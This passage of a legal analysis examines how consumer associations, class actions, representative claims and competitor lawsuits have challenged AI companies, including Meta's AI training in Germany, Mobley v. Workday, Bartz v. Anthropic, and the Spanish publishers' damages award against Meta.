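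The law firm Freshfields (2025) describes the postponement as voluntary and estimates the delay at about a year. Meta credited feedback from regulators. The association's letter was one of several objections, so its contribution to the delay and the new safeguards cannot be measured, but the pressure on Meta in 2024 clearly changed more than the 2025 lawsuit did.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied to Cologne's Higher Regional Court for an interim injunction on 12 May 2025. The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day, four days before the training was due to begin. In urgent proceedings, judges make only a summary review, and a fact counts as established if it is slightly more likely to be true than not. The Cologne judges also had no time to refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice.

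One of the association's arguments relied on the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms to combine personal data from different services without consent. Meta was about to put Facebook and Instagram posts into a single training set. The judges accepted that an association may sue under the act, as the Bamberg court later did for the Digital Services Act. But they held that "combining" means deliberately linking data about the same person, which Meta did not intend to do. They acknowledged that some German scholars disagree.

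The association mainly argued that Meta had no legitimate interest under the GDPR that could justify the training. A company that relies on this ground must pursue a legitimate aim and need the data to achieve it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The judges readily accepted Meta's aim of adapting a chatbot to regional habits. Meta also had to prove that it needed the data. The association suggested that Meta could instead use anonymised or artificially generated data, or only users' conversations with its AI, but the judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative within the limits of urgent proceedings.

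When the judges weighed the interests, they found that people who had posted after 26 June 2024 should have expected such training, since Meta had announced it by then. Users had no reason to expect it for older posts, but they could still object. The association reported cases in which the objection procedure had failed. Meta submitted a manager's statement that the procedure worked apart from the usual error rates, and the judges believed Meta.

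People who appear in other users' posts cannot prevent the use of their data in this way. The judges considered the intrusion fairly slight, because the posts were already public and a model is unlikely to reproduce a detail that occurs only once in its training data.

Sensitive data caused the greatest legal difficulty. The judges accepted that the training set would contain some, including information about people who had never published it themselves. Article 9, read literally, would forbid using it, but the judges held that where a company does not seek out such data, the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for its removal. They based this on a 2019 ruling of the Court of Justice on search engines. They also argued that the EU could hardly pursue its stated goal of leading in trustworthy AI if the GDPR made training on mass data impossible. They acknowledged that a full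 trial might require a reference to the Court of Justice on this point.

The judges gave weight to the regulators' position throughout. They saw no reason to depart, in urgent proceedings, from safeguards that regulators had worked out over several months. The DPC had not prohibited the training and intended to watch its effects closely, with a report from Meta due in October 2025, and the judges took this as agreement with their own view. It is weaker support than it sounds, because a regulator that has not banned something may not have decided yet.

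### Criticism of the ruling, and what came after

In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch attacks both the procedure and the court's understanding of the technology. According to two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, the judges said there that Meta's plan would clearly violate the Digital Markets Act, then decided the opposite overnight. The day before the hearing, the DPC had published a one-page statement that mentioned no provision of the GDPR. The manager's statements did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence, and the manager lived in California, where the threat of prosecution in Germany may be little deterrent.

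Pesch's technical objection is that the court did not know what it was assessing. The judgment does not mention Llama, the model Meta was training, or say that such a general-purpose model can be used for many things beyond a social network. Researchers have extracted training data from several models, including versions of Llama, and the data extracted from such models includes personal contact details. Models also produce false information about real people, and sensitive data can bias later decisions such as hiring. Pesch concludes that a court cannot dismiss these risks while experts still understand them poorly.

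The point about Llama is sound, because training data is easier to extract from a general-purpose model than from a search or transcription feature inside an app. But Pesch goes too far in writing that the court offered no substantial arguments about risk. The judges discussed the danger that a model memorises personal data and the difficulty of deleting it later. Meta told them that it would leave such data out of future training runs, so the information would gradually fade, and they noted that the association had not seriously contested this. Eleven days was too short to settle the technical question of whether Meta was right.

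The defeat may have done some harm beyond the case. According to Pesch's sources, the head of Hamburg's data protection authority said at the hearing that he would start urgent proceedings against Meta. After the ruling he dropped the plan for the sake of a consistent European position. In the judgment's milder account, he largely shared the court's view but had doubts about certain data, such as credit card numbers. The official minutes do not record what he said.

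Meta began training on 27 May 2025. A month later the Dutch foundation SOMI asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop it. The court rejected the application on 12 August because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April and had waited too long. Pesch objects that challenging training already under way differs from challenging planned training, and that important details emerged only at the Cologne hearing. If other courts follow this ruling, an association will have only a few weeks after a company's announcement to prepare an urgent case about a technology it cannot inspect.

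Both rulings were provisional, so no court in these proceedings decided whether the training was lawful. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the Cologne decision cannot be appealed, but the association can still bring an ordinary lawsuit. The association said at the time that it would consider one, according to *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, a news agency report. The report also quotes another organisation, which was planning an EU-wide case and warned that Meta could face claims from up to 400 million users.

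### Emotion-reading screens in São Paulo

The Brazilian consumer institute Idec won its case against ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line. In 2018 ViaQuatro installed advertising screens with cameras on platform doors. Software estimated the age, gender and emotional reaction of people looking at the screens, and passengers could not see how it worked. Idec brought a public civil action that August, and within weeks a judge ordered the company to switch the cameras off.

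ViaQuatro said the system produced only anonymous statistics, but the trial court ruled against it in 2021 because passengers had not consented to the capture of their images for commercial purposes. The court awarded R$100,000 in collective damages, which São Paulo's appeal court raised to R$500,000 in 2023. In Brazil such damages go to a public fund rather than to the people affected. The interim order probably mattered more, since without it the cameras could have stayed on for almost three years before the trial court ruled.

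### Does the visible breach decide the case?

Consumer associations have won cases over things users could see and over systems they could not. Verbraucherzentrale NRW won with three chatbot answers as evidence, vzbv won with three screens, and the Bamberg court ruled against TikTok over a menu option that was hard to find. Associations also won against Snap, whose advertising system is no more visible to its users than Meta's training is, and in a case where metro passengers could see a camera but not what the software inferred from their faces. In these last two cases, the association won because the company had already disclosed what the system did, and the court could judge the practice without examining how it worked.

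An association seeking an injunction also has the advantage of not having to explain why a system went wrong. If the Hamm court had required such an explanation, the association might well have lost its case over the same chatbot answers.

The Meta case fits the pattern less well than it seems. Meta had announced the training publicly, and nobody disputed that it would use personal data. The association lost on sensitive data because of how the judges read Article 9, and it is not clear that better technical evidence would have helped. The judges distinguished earlier rulings of the Court of Justice partly because one concerned personalised advertising, for which Meta had deliberately used personal data. Snap's use of My AI chats was also for advertising. The purpose of the processing may therefore explain the different results just as well as visibility does.

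Facts hidden from the association did matter on other points in the Meta case. The association could not show that artificial data would work equally well, how often objections failed, or how much the finished model would retain. Its evidence on the objections consisted of individual complaints, against a statement from inside the company.

There are other explanations for the defeat. The Cologne judges had eleven days, while the court in the Aesthetify case had eleven months and the court in the Snap case had more than two years. Regulators had spent a year on Meta's plans and had not forbidden them. An injunction would also have cost Meta far more than a new popup costs Snap, and judges may hesitate to halt a major project after a summary review. One defeat is not enough to tell which of these causes mattered. An ordinary lawsuit over the same training, with independent experts, would be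 a much better test.

Associations also choose their cases, and they have good reason to prefer those they can prove with a screenshot. Their victories are therefore weak evidence of how they would fare against AI harms in general. None of these courts had to decide whether a model treats one group worse than another. If a bank's software rejected too many applicants from one part of a city, each applicant would see only their own rejection.

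## When can many AI harms be tried as one class action?

The same software would have assessed all of the bank's rejected applicants, so a US federal court could examine the software once and apply its findings to every applicant's case. Class actions work best against a company that treated everyone alike and kept records of it. They work badly for harms caused by a chatbot, which holds a different conversation with each user. Many customers of AI companies cannot bring class actions because they accepted terms that require private arbitration of disputes.

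### What a US judge has to find

Every class must meet four conditions under Rule 23. It must have too many members for each to join the lawsuit individually (numerosity), which is rarely in doubt with a popular AI product. The members must share at least one question whose answer helps to decide all their claims. The people who sue must have claims typical of the rest. They and their lawyers must represent the class adequately, without serious conflicts of interest.

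A class that seeks damages must also show that the common questions predominate over those that differ from person to person, and that a class action is a better way to resolve the dispute than the alternatives. A class that seeks only an injunction does not have to show predominance, but a single order must suit all its members.

The Supreme Court explained what counts as a common question in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). About 1.5 million women alleged that Wal-Mart paid and promoted them less than men. Local managers had made these decisions at their own discretion, and the court found no common reason behind the millions of separate decisions. If an employer instead gave every applicant the same biased test, the court said, the applicants would clearly share a common question.

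A scoring model resembles such a test. If the bank's model deducts points for certain postcodes, a statistician can compare the scores of thousands of applicants, and the result will help all of them or none. Whether each applicant would otherwise have received a loan is still an individual question, but a court can leave it until later.

The retailer's customers will find it harder to combine their claims if the chatbot's wording varied from customer to customer, but it helps if the retailer kept its chat logs and a search finds the same false statement in most of them.

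### Mobley v. Workday: one hiring system or thousands?

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. The claimants allege that some rejections came within hours, which they take as a sign that no person had reviewed the applications (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

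Mobley argues that Workday, though not the employer in any of these cases, acted as the employers' "agent" (Law and the Workplace, 2025). Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed in July 2024 because the employers had allegedly handed part of the hiring process to software that recommended some applicants and rejected others. She said that, by contrast, a vendor would not be liable for a spreadsheet that only sorts people by criteria the employer has chosen. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the claim of "disparate impact", which means that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

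The agent theory matters for group litigation as well as for liability. Without it, applicants would have to sue each employer separately, and few would know which employers had switched on the AI features.

On 16 May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed as a group. The federal age-discrimination law uses an opt-in "collective" instead of a Rule 23 class, and its members need only be "similarly situated". Lin treated Workday's recommendation system as one policy, so the same evidence could show for everyone whether it disadvantaged applicants over 40 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

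Workday objected that employers can turn off the AI features. Lin answered that the collective includes only people the AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Workday also pointed to differences in the applicants' qualifications. Lin accepted that these may affect who can claim damages, but said that all members shared the alleged injury, which was having to compete on unequal terms.

The ruling's only direct effect was to let the claimants notify possible members. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the bar at this first stage as low and notes that employers typically try to break up the collective after exchanging evidence with the claimants. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. According to KCCR, a little over 15,000 applicants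 joined by the deadline of 7 March 2026. That is a tiny share, even allowing for the many people who were under 40 or whom the AI never assessed, and it illustrates how much an opt-in rule can shrink a case.

The claims have mostly survived. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age law's disparate-impact rule does not protect job applicants. She dismissed the California-law claims but let the claimants revise them. In June she accepted the revised claims because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

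On 14 September 2026 the claimants asked Lin to certify nationwide Rule 23 classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. To win damages for these classes they must show predominance, which she did not require in 2025. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to dissolve the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

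- The case concerns three features, which two different companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them.
- There is no evidence that the AI assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined.
- The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
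- Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The comparison between employers is only limited evidence of bias, because most applications end in rejection or silence whatever the software does. By the claimants' figures, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every thirteen applications. A biased model would produce different success rates for older and younger applicants, and those rates can't be worked out from individual stories.

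The missing age data is a more serious problem, since nobody can calculate such rates without it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years might substitute for ages when the parties decided whom to notify, and a statistician could perhaps use them too. The objection about three separate features also has some force, but she could address it by certifying a narrower class for one feature. The hearing on both motions is due on 9 March 2027.

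A California suit against another hiring-software company, Eightfold AI, may avoid some of these difficulties. According to HR Dive, the suit alleges that Eightfold compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. The claimants can try to prove that practice without showing who lost a job because of it.

### Bartz v. Anthropic: a class built from a list

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Three authors sued in August 2024. Publishers Weekly (2025) reports that Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was "fair use", which copyright law permits without the owner's consent. He also ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. The remaining claim, over the pirated copies, was well suited to a class action because it did not depend on how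 much any particular book had influenced the model.

Anthropic objected that it would be a nightmare to work out which books it had taken and who owned them. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) describes how the company had already done much of this work to find duplicates, because training on several copies of a book made the model memorise the text and perform worse. Anthropic had obtained catalogues with the books' ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify published editions, and hash values, short codes computed from a file's contents. An ISBN can lead to a copyright registration, which names the presumed owner.

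The authors proposed classes for pirated books and for books that Anthropic had bought and scanned. On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified only a class of owners of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. He left out a third library, Books3, because its files were less complete and had less identifying information, according to the law firm Benesch. He also rejected the class for scanned books. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) points out that he devised the final definition himself after both sides had submitted their arguments, so neither had a proper chance to address it.

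To be in the class, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The list eventually contained 482,460 works, about 7% of the roughly seven million copies that Anthropic had downloaded. Some of the other copies were duplicates, but many owners were excluded because they had never registered their books. Excluding the people whose claims would have been hardest to prove helped make the class easy to manage.

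Certification greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. US copyright law generally allows $750 to $150,000 per infringed work without proof of loss, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. The original claimants sued over six books, so Anthropic risked at most $900,000 in such damages. For all the works on the final list, the range is $362 million to $72 billion. Avery Williams, a litigator quoted in The Recorder after certification, predicted that the potential damages might soon motivate Anthropic to settle.

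In August 2025, the month after certification, the parties agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. Anthropic's request for an appeal court to review the certification was still pending. The June ruling had also put pressure on Anthropic to settle, because it removed the company's main defence for the pirated library. But if that ruling had applied to only six books, Anthropic could have afforded the damages. Because the case settled, no appeal court has decided whether Alsup was right to certify the class.

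By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works, while 350 valid opt-outs covered only 1,802. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved the deal on 20 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Class members gave up their claims over past downloading and training, but kept those over Claude's outputs and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed.

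Some of those who left the class sued again. In December 2025 six authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou, brought claims against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity. They avoided a class action because they did not want to settle "for pennies on the dollar", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). Each wants an individual jury trial and $150,000 per work from each company, or $900,000 per book. Publishers Weekly reports that their lawyers are paying the costs in return for 35% of any winnings.

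Anthropic's lawyers had opposed certification by arguing that copyright law's statutory damages already make individual cases worth bringing, the Daily Journal reports. That may be true for a well-known author with a lawyer willing to advance the costs, but most of the class evidently preferred $3,000 without a trial.

### The same promise to every subscriber

Another case against Anthropic concerns advertising, where common proof is often easiest to find. On its website, Anthropic promises subscribers to its two Max plans "5x" or "20x more usage" than its Pro plan. These multiples apply to each five-hour session, but the plans also have weekly limits. The claimants calculate that, for one version of Claude, the Max plans allow only 3.5 and 6 times as much use per week as Pro. The Max plans cost $100 and $200 a month, compared with $17 to $20 for Pro. On those figures, a subscriber who used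 the full weekly allowance would get less use per dollar from Max than from Pro.

Anthropic argued that it had disclosed the limits and had not promised fixed rates, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, dated 6 November 2026, let the case proceed. Customers pay by the month, and Magistrate Judge Alex Tse thought they might reasonably expect the advertised multiples to hold for the month. He dismissed some claims but allowed the claimants to revise them. No court has yet certified the class or found that Anthropic misled anyone.

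The legal test is whether a significant portion of reasonable consumers could be misled. This makes a class action easier, because the claimants need not prove what each subscriber believed. Differences between subscribers could still be an obstacle. One of the California statutes protects only people who buy for personal use, and Tse dismissed Karl Kahn's claim under it because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he had. The Max plans include a programming tool, which many subscribers presumably use for work. Others may never have reached a weekly limit.

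### Why chatbot injury suits stay separate

Families who blame chatbots for suicides and other serious harm have generally sued individually, with judges coordinating the cases. One judge handles the steps the cases share, such as disclosure and arguments about which legal claims are possible, and may select a few cases for early trial. Those verdicts do not bind the other families, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

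The main obstacle to a class action is predominance, the requirement that questions common to the class outweigh individual ones. Each user had their own conversations, perhaps over months and with several versions of the model. A court has to ask what the chatbot wrote, how the user responded, and what part illness, family troubles or other influences played. Bot Mutiny mentions a suit involving Google's Gemini and a 13-year-old girl that relies on her school's logs of her searches, which cannot establish what happened to another child. Chatbot injuries probably vary even more than those in *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), where the Supreme Court rejected a huge class of people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposure, illnesses and medical histories differed too much.

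The cases do have questions in common, such as whether a company tested how its model responds to suicidal users and whether its managers knew that a safeguard failed in long conversations. Rule 23 allows a judge to certify a class for a single issue of this kind, but the families have little reason to want such a class. A claim over a death is large enough to attract a lawyer on its own, and coordination lets the families share evidence without giving up control of their own cases.

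### Terms of use that rule out a class

A company may be able to stop a class action before a judge considers Rule 23. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker, and a class waiver requires each customer to bring their claim alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law protects such clauses even if a state considers them unfair to people with small claims. If the retailer's terms included these clauses, each customer would again have to pursue a €25 loss alone.

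AI companies differ in whether their consumer terms require arbitration, and they revise those terms often. OpenAI's 2025 terms for US consumers required arbitration and excluded class actions, though users could opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers brought similar claims, an arbitration service would handle them in batches. Batching weakens mass arbitration, in which lawyers file thousands of individual claims and the company has to pay fees on each. Microsoft's consumer terms, which cover its Copilot assistant, also contained an arbitration clause and a class action waiver. Anthropic's and Google's consumer terms instead sent disputes to the California courts, which is consistent with Anthropic asking the court to dismiss the usage case.

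A clause may also fail because the company did not present it clearly. Bot Mutiny reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, tried to force arbitration in a proposed class action over automatic subscription renewals. A federal judge refused because the notice of the terms on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* describes a proposed class action, filed in October 2026, over OpenAI's alleged use of millions of young users' data without valid consent. OpenAI may invoke its arbitration clause, but many US states let minors cancel contracts.

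Arbitration clauses do not normally bind people who never agreed to them. The writers in *Bartz* sued as copyright owners, and Mobley's complaint is about software that employers chose. The people best placed to form a class against an AI company are therefore often not its customers. Regulators can also sue, even if customers agreed to arbitration. In the European Union, rules on unfair contract terms make it hard for a company to impose an arbitration clause on consumers.

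### England's "same interest" rule

Outside competition law, an English claimant can represent others only if they all have the "same interest" in the claim. The others do not have to sign up, and the claimant does not need a court's permission to start. However, the rule has proved very hard to use for damages.

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had tracked them in 2011 and 2012 by getting around the privacy settings of Apple's browser. To avoid examining individual cases, he claimed the same sum for every user for losing control of their data. He suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court held that the data protection law then in force compensated only financial loss or distress, which each person would have to prove. It also noted that the tracking had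 affected some users far more than others.

The court suggested a two-stage process, in which a representative first obtains a declaration that the company broke the law and individuals then claim their own damages. This would provide some oversight, since a court would rule on the company's practice. But the first stage brings in no money, so investors who fund such cases have little reason to support it.

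*Prismall v Google and DeepMind* had the same problem under a different law. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients for an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. Andrew Prismall sued on the patients' behalf for misuse of private information. To give them all the same interest, he had to leave out details specific to any one patient, such as a sensitive diagnosis. This left the weakest possible version of the claim, because it had to cover even patients whose records contained almost nothing private. The Court of Appeal upheld the claim's dismissal in December 2024.

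The representative claim in *Getty Images v Stability AI* failed at an earlier point, because of how the group was defined. The photo agency Getty sued Stability, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for using photographs in training. One of Getty's co-claimants, a photographer's company, wanted to represent about 50,000 others who had licensed their work exclusively to Getty. The proposed group consisted of those whose copyright Stability had infringed, so nobody could have known who belonged to it until the case was over. The High Court rejected the representative claim in January 2025. Getty's own claims went to trial and largely failed that November, though the judge later allowed an appeal on one copyright point.

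*Bartz* avoided the problem with Getty's definition because its list contained the books Anthropic had downloaded, whether or not the downloading was unlawful. A better definition might have fixed the group in *Getty*, but it would not have helped Lloyd or Prismall. Some representative claims can still proceed in England. In 2024 the Court of Appeal let one over secret commissions go ahead in *Commission Recovery v Marks & Clerk*. But a claim for damages over an AI system that affected people in different ways would face serious difficulty.

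### Which AI harms suit a class?

The class settlements over SafeRent's tenant scores and Clearview AI's database of faces also involved companies that had treated large numbers of people in much the same way. Claims over generated images are harder to group into one class. If an image generator lets users create sexual pictures of real people, the company's decision to release it without a safeguard is common to all the victims. But different users requested the pictures, which vary in content and in how widely they spread. The company's records may show the requests without identifying the people in the pictures.

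The table rates the chances of common proof under US law. The ratings are judgements based on a small number of cases, several still at an early stage.

| Harm | Likelihood of common proof | Reasons | Main example and its stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | High if one model assesses everyone; lower if each customer configures it | One statistical analysis can test all the scores, but who lost a job or loan is an individual question | *Mobley v. Workday*: age collective preliminarily certified; hearing due in March 2027 |
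| Data taking | High if records show whose data the company took | The company did the same thing to everyone, although consent and loss may differ | *Bartz v. Anthropic*: class certified; settlement approved and under appeal |
| False advertising | High if everyone saw the same wording | The test concerns a reasonable consumer, although people may have bought for different purposes | Claude usage limits: allowed to proceed; no class certified |
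| Conversation | Low for injuries; moderate if logs show the same false statement to many users | Each exchange differs, and so do the causes and extent of an injury | Chatbot injury cases: coordinated individual suits |
| Generated images | Low to moderate for damages; higher for an order to add a safeguard | The design is common, but the requests, pictures and harm to each person differ | No certified class among the cases discussed here |

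## Do competitors' lawsuits check AI companies?

A rival company avoids several of the problems that make class actions difficult. It sues over its own losses, so no judge has to certify a class, and it often hasn't accepted the defendant's terms of use. It may also have the money and technical knowledge to sue an AI company. In November 2025, a Madrid court awarded Spanish news publishers about €479 million against Meta, more than the privacy fine that preceded their case. But companies sue to protect their revenue, which a rival's dangerous AI system does not always reduce.

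### Why a rival might sue

A company that obeys a costly rule can lose customers to a rival that ignores it. The company may also understand the rival's breach better than the people affected. An applicant rejected by hiring software sees only the rejection, but a maker of competing software knows what proper bias testing involves and can recognise when a rival claims a level of accuracy that no such product achieves.

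In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the US Supreme Court also reasoned that competitors may notice unfair practices sooner than regulators do, and understand them better. It let POM Wonderful, a juice maker, sue over the label of Coca-Cola's "pomegranate blueberry" drink, which contained only 0.3% pomegranate juice. Competitors' knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will win, however, and in 2016 a jury found for Coca-Cola.

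### How German companies police one another

The ruling on the Aesthetify chatbot was based on Germany's law against unfair competition. That law lets a competitor seek an injunction without proving that it lost a particular customer, provided it does more than occasional business in the field.

A competitor normally begins by sending a warning letter, like the one Aesthetify received, to demand a signed undertaking not to repeat the breach. If the recipient signs, the dispute usually ends there, but the recipient must pay a penalty for any later breach. If the recipient refuses, the competitor can ask a court for an injunction, and for damages if the breach was deliberate or careless.

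Two publishers followed these steps against Google in LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May 2026, although they relied on their right to a business reputation rather than on competition law. Google's AI-generated search summaries had linked them with fraud and subscription traps. According to the publishers, the software had mixed in information about other companies. They sent a warning letter on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and about three weeks later Google asked for more information. In court, Google argued that the summary had since changed and that the matter was no longer urgent. The judges still prohibited most of the statements, under threat of a fine.

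Competitors can also sue over breaches of other laws, but only if the provision is a rule of market conduct. This means the legislature must have intended it, at least in part, to regulate how companies behave in the market, in the interest of consumers, competitors or other market participants. A rule that only controls who may enter the market does not qualify. Competitors also cannot rely on a law that already contains a complete system of remedies.

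### Which AI Act duties could a rival enforce?

A legal commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, argues that competitors could sue to enforce two duties on developers of general-purpose models: having a policy for complying with copyright law and publishing a summary of their training content. The Act's preamble justifies the copyright policy by the need for a "level playing field" among developers, which is strong evidence that the rule protects competitors. The summary should help copyright owners, who take part in the market by selling licences, enforce their rights. German courts sometimes accept a supplier as a competitor, so authors might be able to sue, as might rival developers.

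The AI Act's remedies are probably not a complete system that excludes lawsuits by competitors. They are less detailed than the GDPR's, and competitors can already sue over breaches of the GDPR. The Munich judges also noted that the AI Act's right to complain to an authority is in addition to the remedies in other laws. But they were not deciding a competitor's claim, and the commentary is an argument about how courts should rule.

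The first disputes may well concern labels on AI-generated content, since anyone can see whether a video has one. Heuking's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's forecast from shortly before the labelling duties began in August, warns of standardised letters to influencers, online shops and other small businesses. The meaning of "deepfake" is unsettled, and the duty to label may extend to old posts still online. The Wettbewerbszentrale, a German business association that brings unfair competition cases, advised in February 2026 that content need not be fully photorealistic to require a label.

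German law already limits the profit from such warning letters. Since a reform in 2020, competitors generally cannot reclaim the cost of a warning about missing information or labels online. Courts can also reject a claim as abusive if, for example, a tiny company sends far more letters than its business justifies.

It is harder to predict how courts will treat the duties that matter most for safety. The Wolters Kluwer commentary cites a Cologne decision that let a claimant enforce a product-safety rule through competition law, which suggests that some duties for high-risk systems could be enforced this way when they begin in December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public. A rival could argue that skipping this work saves a developer a lot of money. The defendant would reply that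 the duty protects everyone, not just buyers and sellers, and so has nothing to do with market conduct.

### A pharmacist enforces privacy law

The Court of Justice removed an important doubt about competitor suits in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided on 4 October 2024. A German pharmacist had sold pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon since 2017, and customers had to enter their names, addresses and details of their orders. Maucher Jenkins' *Action under the Unfair Competition Act by competitor permissible* describes how a rival pharmacist sued over this use of customers' data and won in two courts. The second court held that the orders contained health data, which the seller could not process without the customers' explicit consent.

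Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked whether a competitor could rely on the GDPR when the data belonged to other people (Fratini, 2024). The EU Court of Justice answered that national law may allow it, because the GDPR does not list every possible remedy. It accepted that a competitor may be protecting its own interests rather than privacy, according to the law firm Bristows. LexBlog reports that the judges also thought such a suit could be particularly effective, since one injunction can prevent many violations. They agreed that the orders contained health data, even for medicines sold without a prescription. In March 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the rival pharmacist.

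The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that collects medical details without valid consent. A rival chatbot maker could sue in Germany without needing a user to complain. In other member states, whether a competitor can sue depends on national law, because the Court of Justice permitted such suits but did not require states to allow them.

### Spanish publishers v Meta

In December 2023, 87 Spanish media companies, including the publishers of *El País*, *El Mundo* and *La Vanguardia*, used a similar argument to sue Meta for damages. They argued that they had to ask readers for consent before using their data to target advertisements, while Meta had used far more data without valid consent. As a result, they said, advertisers had spent money with Meta that would otherwise have gone to newspapers. Fortune (2024) reports that Meta's lawyer denied at a preliminary hearing that the company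 had broken EU rules or caused any damage.

The publishers did not have to investigate the privacy breach themselves, because Ireland's Data Protection Commission had already found in December 2022, following binding decisions by the European Data Protection Board, that Meta could not use its contract with users to justify personalised advertising. It fined Meta €390 million (del Castillo 2025, *Meta, la prensa y el dopaje de datos*). Meta then claimed a legitimate interest, which the Court of Justice rejected in July 2023, and later switched to asking for consent. The Madrid court held that Meta had processed the data unlawfully from May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, until the end of July 2023.

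Spanish competition law also required that the breach produce a significant competitive advantage. According to Wolters Kluwer's *AMI vs META*, the court reasoned that Meta would have had data on fewer people, and less data on each, if it had obeyed the GDPR. Meta also had better profiling technology, but competitors with the same technology still could not have matched its profiles because they lacked the data.

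The publishers lost a second claim, that Meta had abused a dominant position, because neither side's experts had identified the market in which Meta was allegedly dominant. No regulator's finding could make up for this. The publishers' knowledge of the industry was evidently less useful than the Irish regulator's work.

The court calculated the damages in four steps:

1. **Meta's revenue in Spain:** The publishers' expert estimated €5.28 billion for the whole period, using Meta's Irish accounts and a Spanish competition authority study. Meta could have produced its Spanish figures but did not, so the court accepted the estimate.
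2. **The unlawful part:** The court counted all of this revenue, because Meta had no valid legal basis for its processing at any time in the period.
3. **The publishers' share:** For each year, the court multiplied Meta's revenue by the publishers' share of all advertising in Spain, online and offline.
4. **The result:** This gave €479.12 million, or about 9% of Meta's estimated revenue. The publishers had asked for €508.6 million. Interest and small awards to two other claimants brought the total to about €542 million.

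The second step is probably the weakest. Some users would have consented if Meta had asked, and Meta could have shown everyone else less personalised advertisements, so it would have kept part of the revenue. The third step assumes that advertisers would have spent the rest elsewhere in the same proportions. Meta argued that advertisers would have spent much less overall without its technology. Del Castillo doubts that the award will survive in full, because it far exceeds what the publishers report earning from digital advertising.

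Meta has appealed, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts. The appeal appears to be pending, and the case may still reach Spain's Supreme Court. Ten Spanish broadcasters have brought a similar claim, which was due for trial in October 2026. They want more than €160 million, according to El Plural's *La batalla por la publicidad enfrenta a las televisiones con Meta* (2026). Another 67 media companies sued in France in April 2025, and Meta expects that trial in 2027.

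The judgment came more than two years after Meta had moved to asking for consent, so it serves as oversight mainly through deterrence. If it survives, companies considering ignoring privacy law will have to account for their competitors' losses as well as a fine. An AI developer that pays for licensed data could try the same argument against a rival that trains on personal data unlawfully. The developer suing would have to prove that the training was unlawful, a point on which the Cologne court provisionally sided with Meta. It would also have to show that the rival's success came from the data rather than from better engineers or more computing power.

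### The narrower American route

In the United States, competitors usually need a false or misleading advertisement to sue an AI company. The Lanham Act, a 1946 federal law, lets a company sue over a false or misleading statement of fact that is likely to influence buyers and harms its own sales or reputation. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that consumers cannot sue under this law, even if an advertisement misled them. A company cannot sue over vague praise such as "the smartest assistant", but it may be able to sue over a specific claim such as "98% accurate". Anthropic's subscribers are challenging its promise of "20x more usage", which is probably specific enough for a rival to challenge too if the rival can show that it lost customers.

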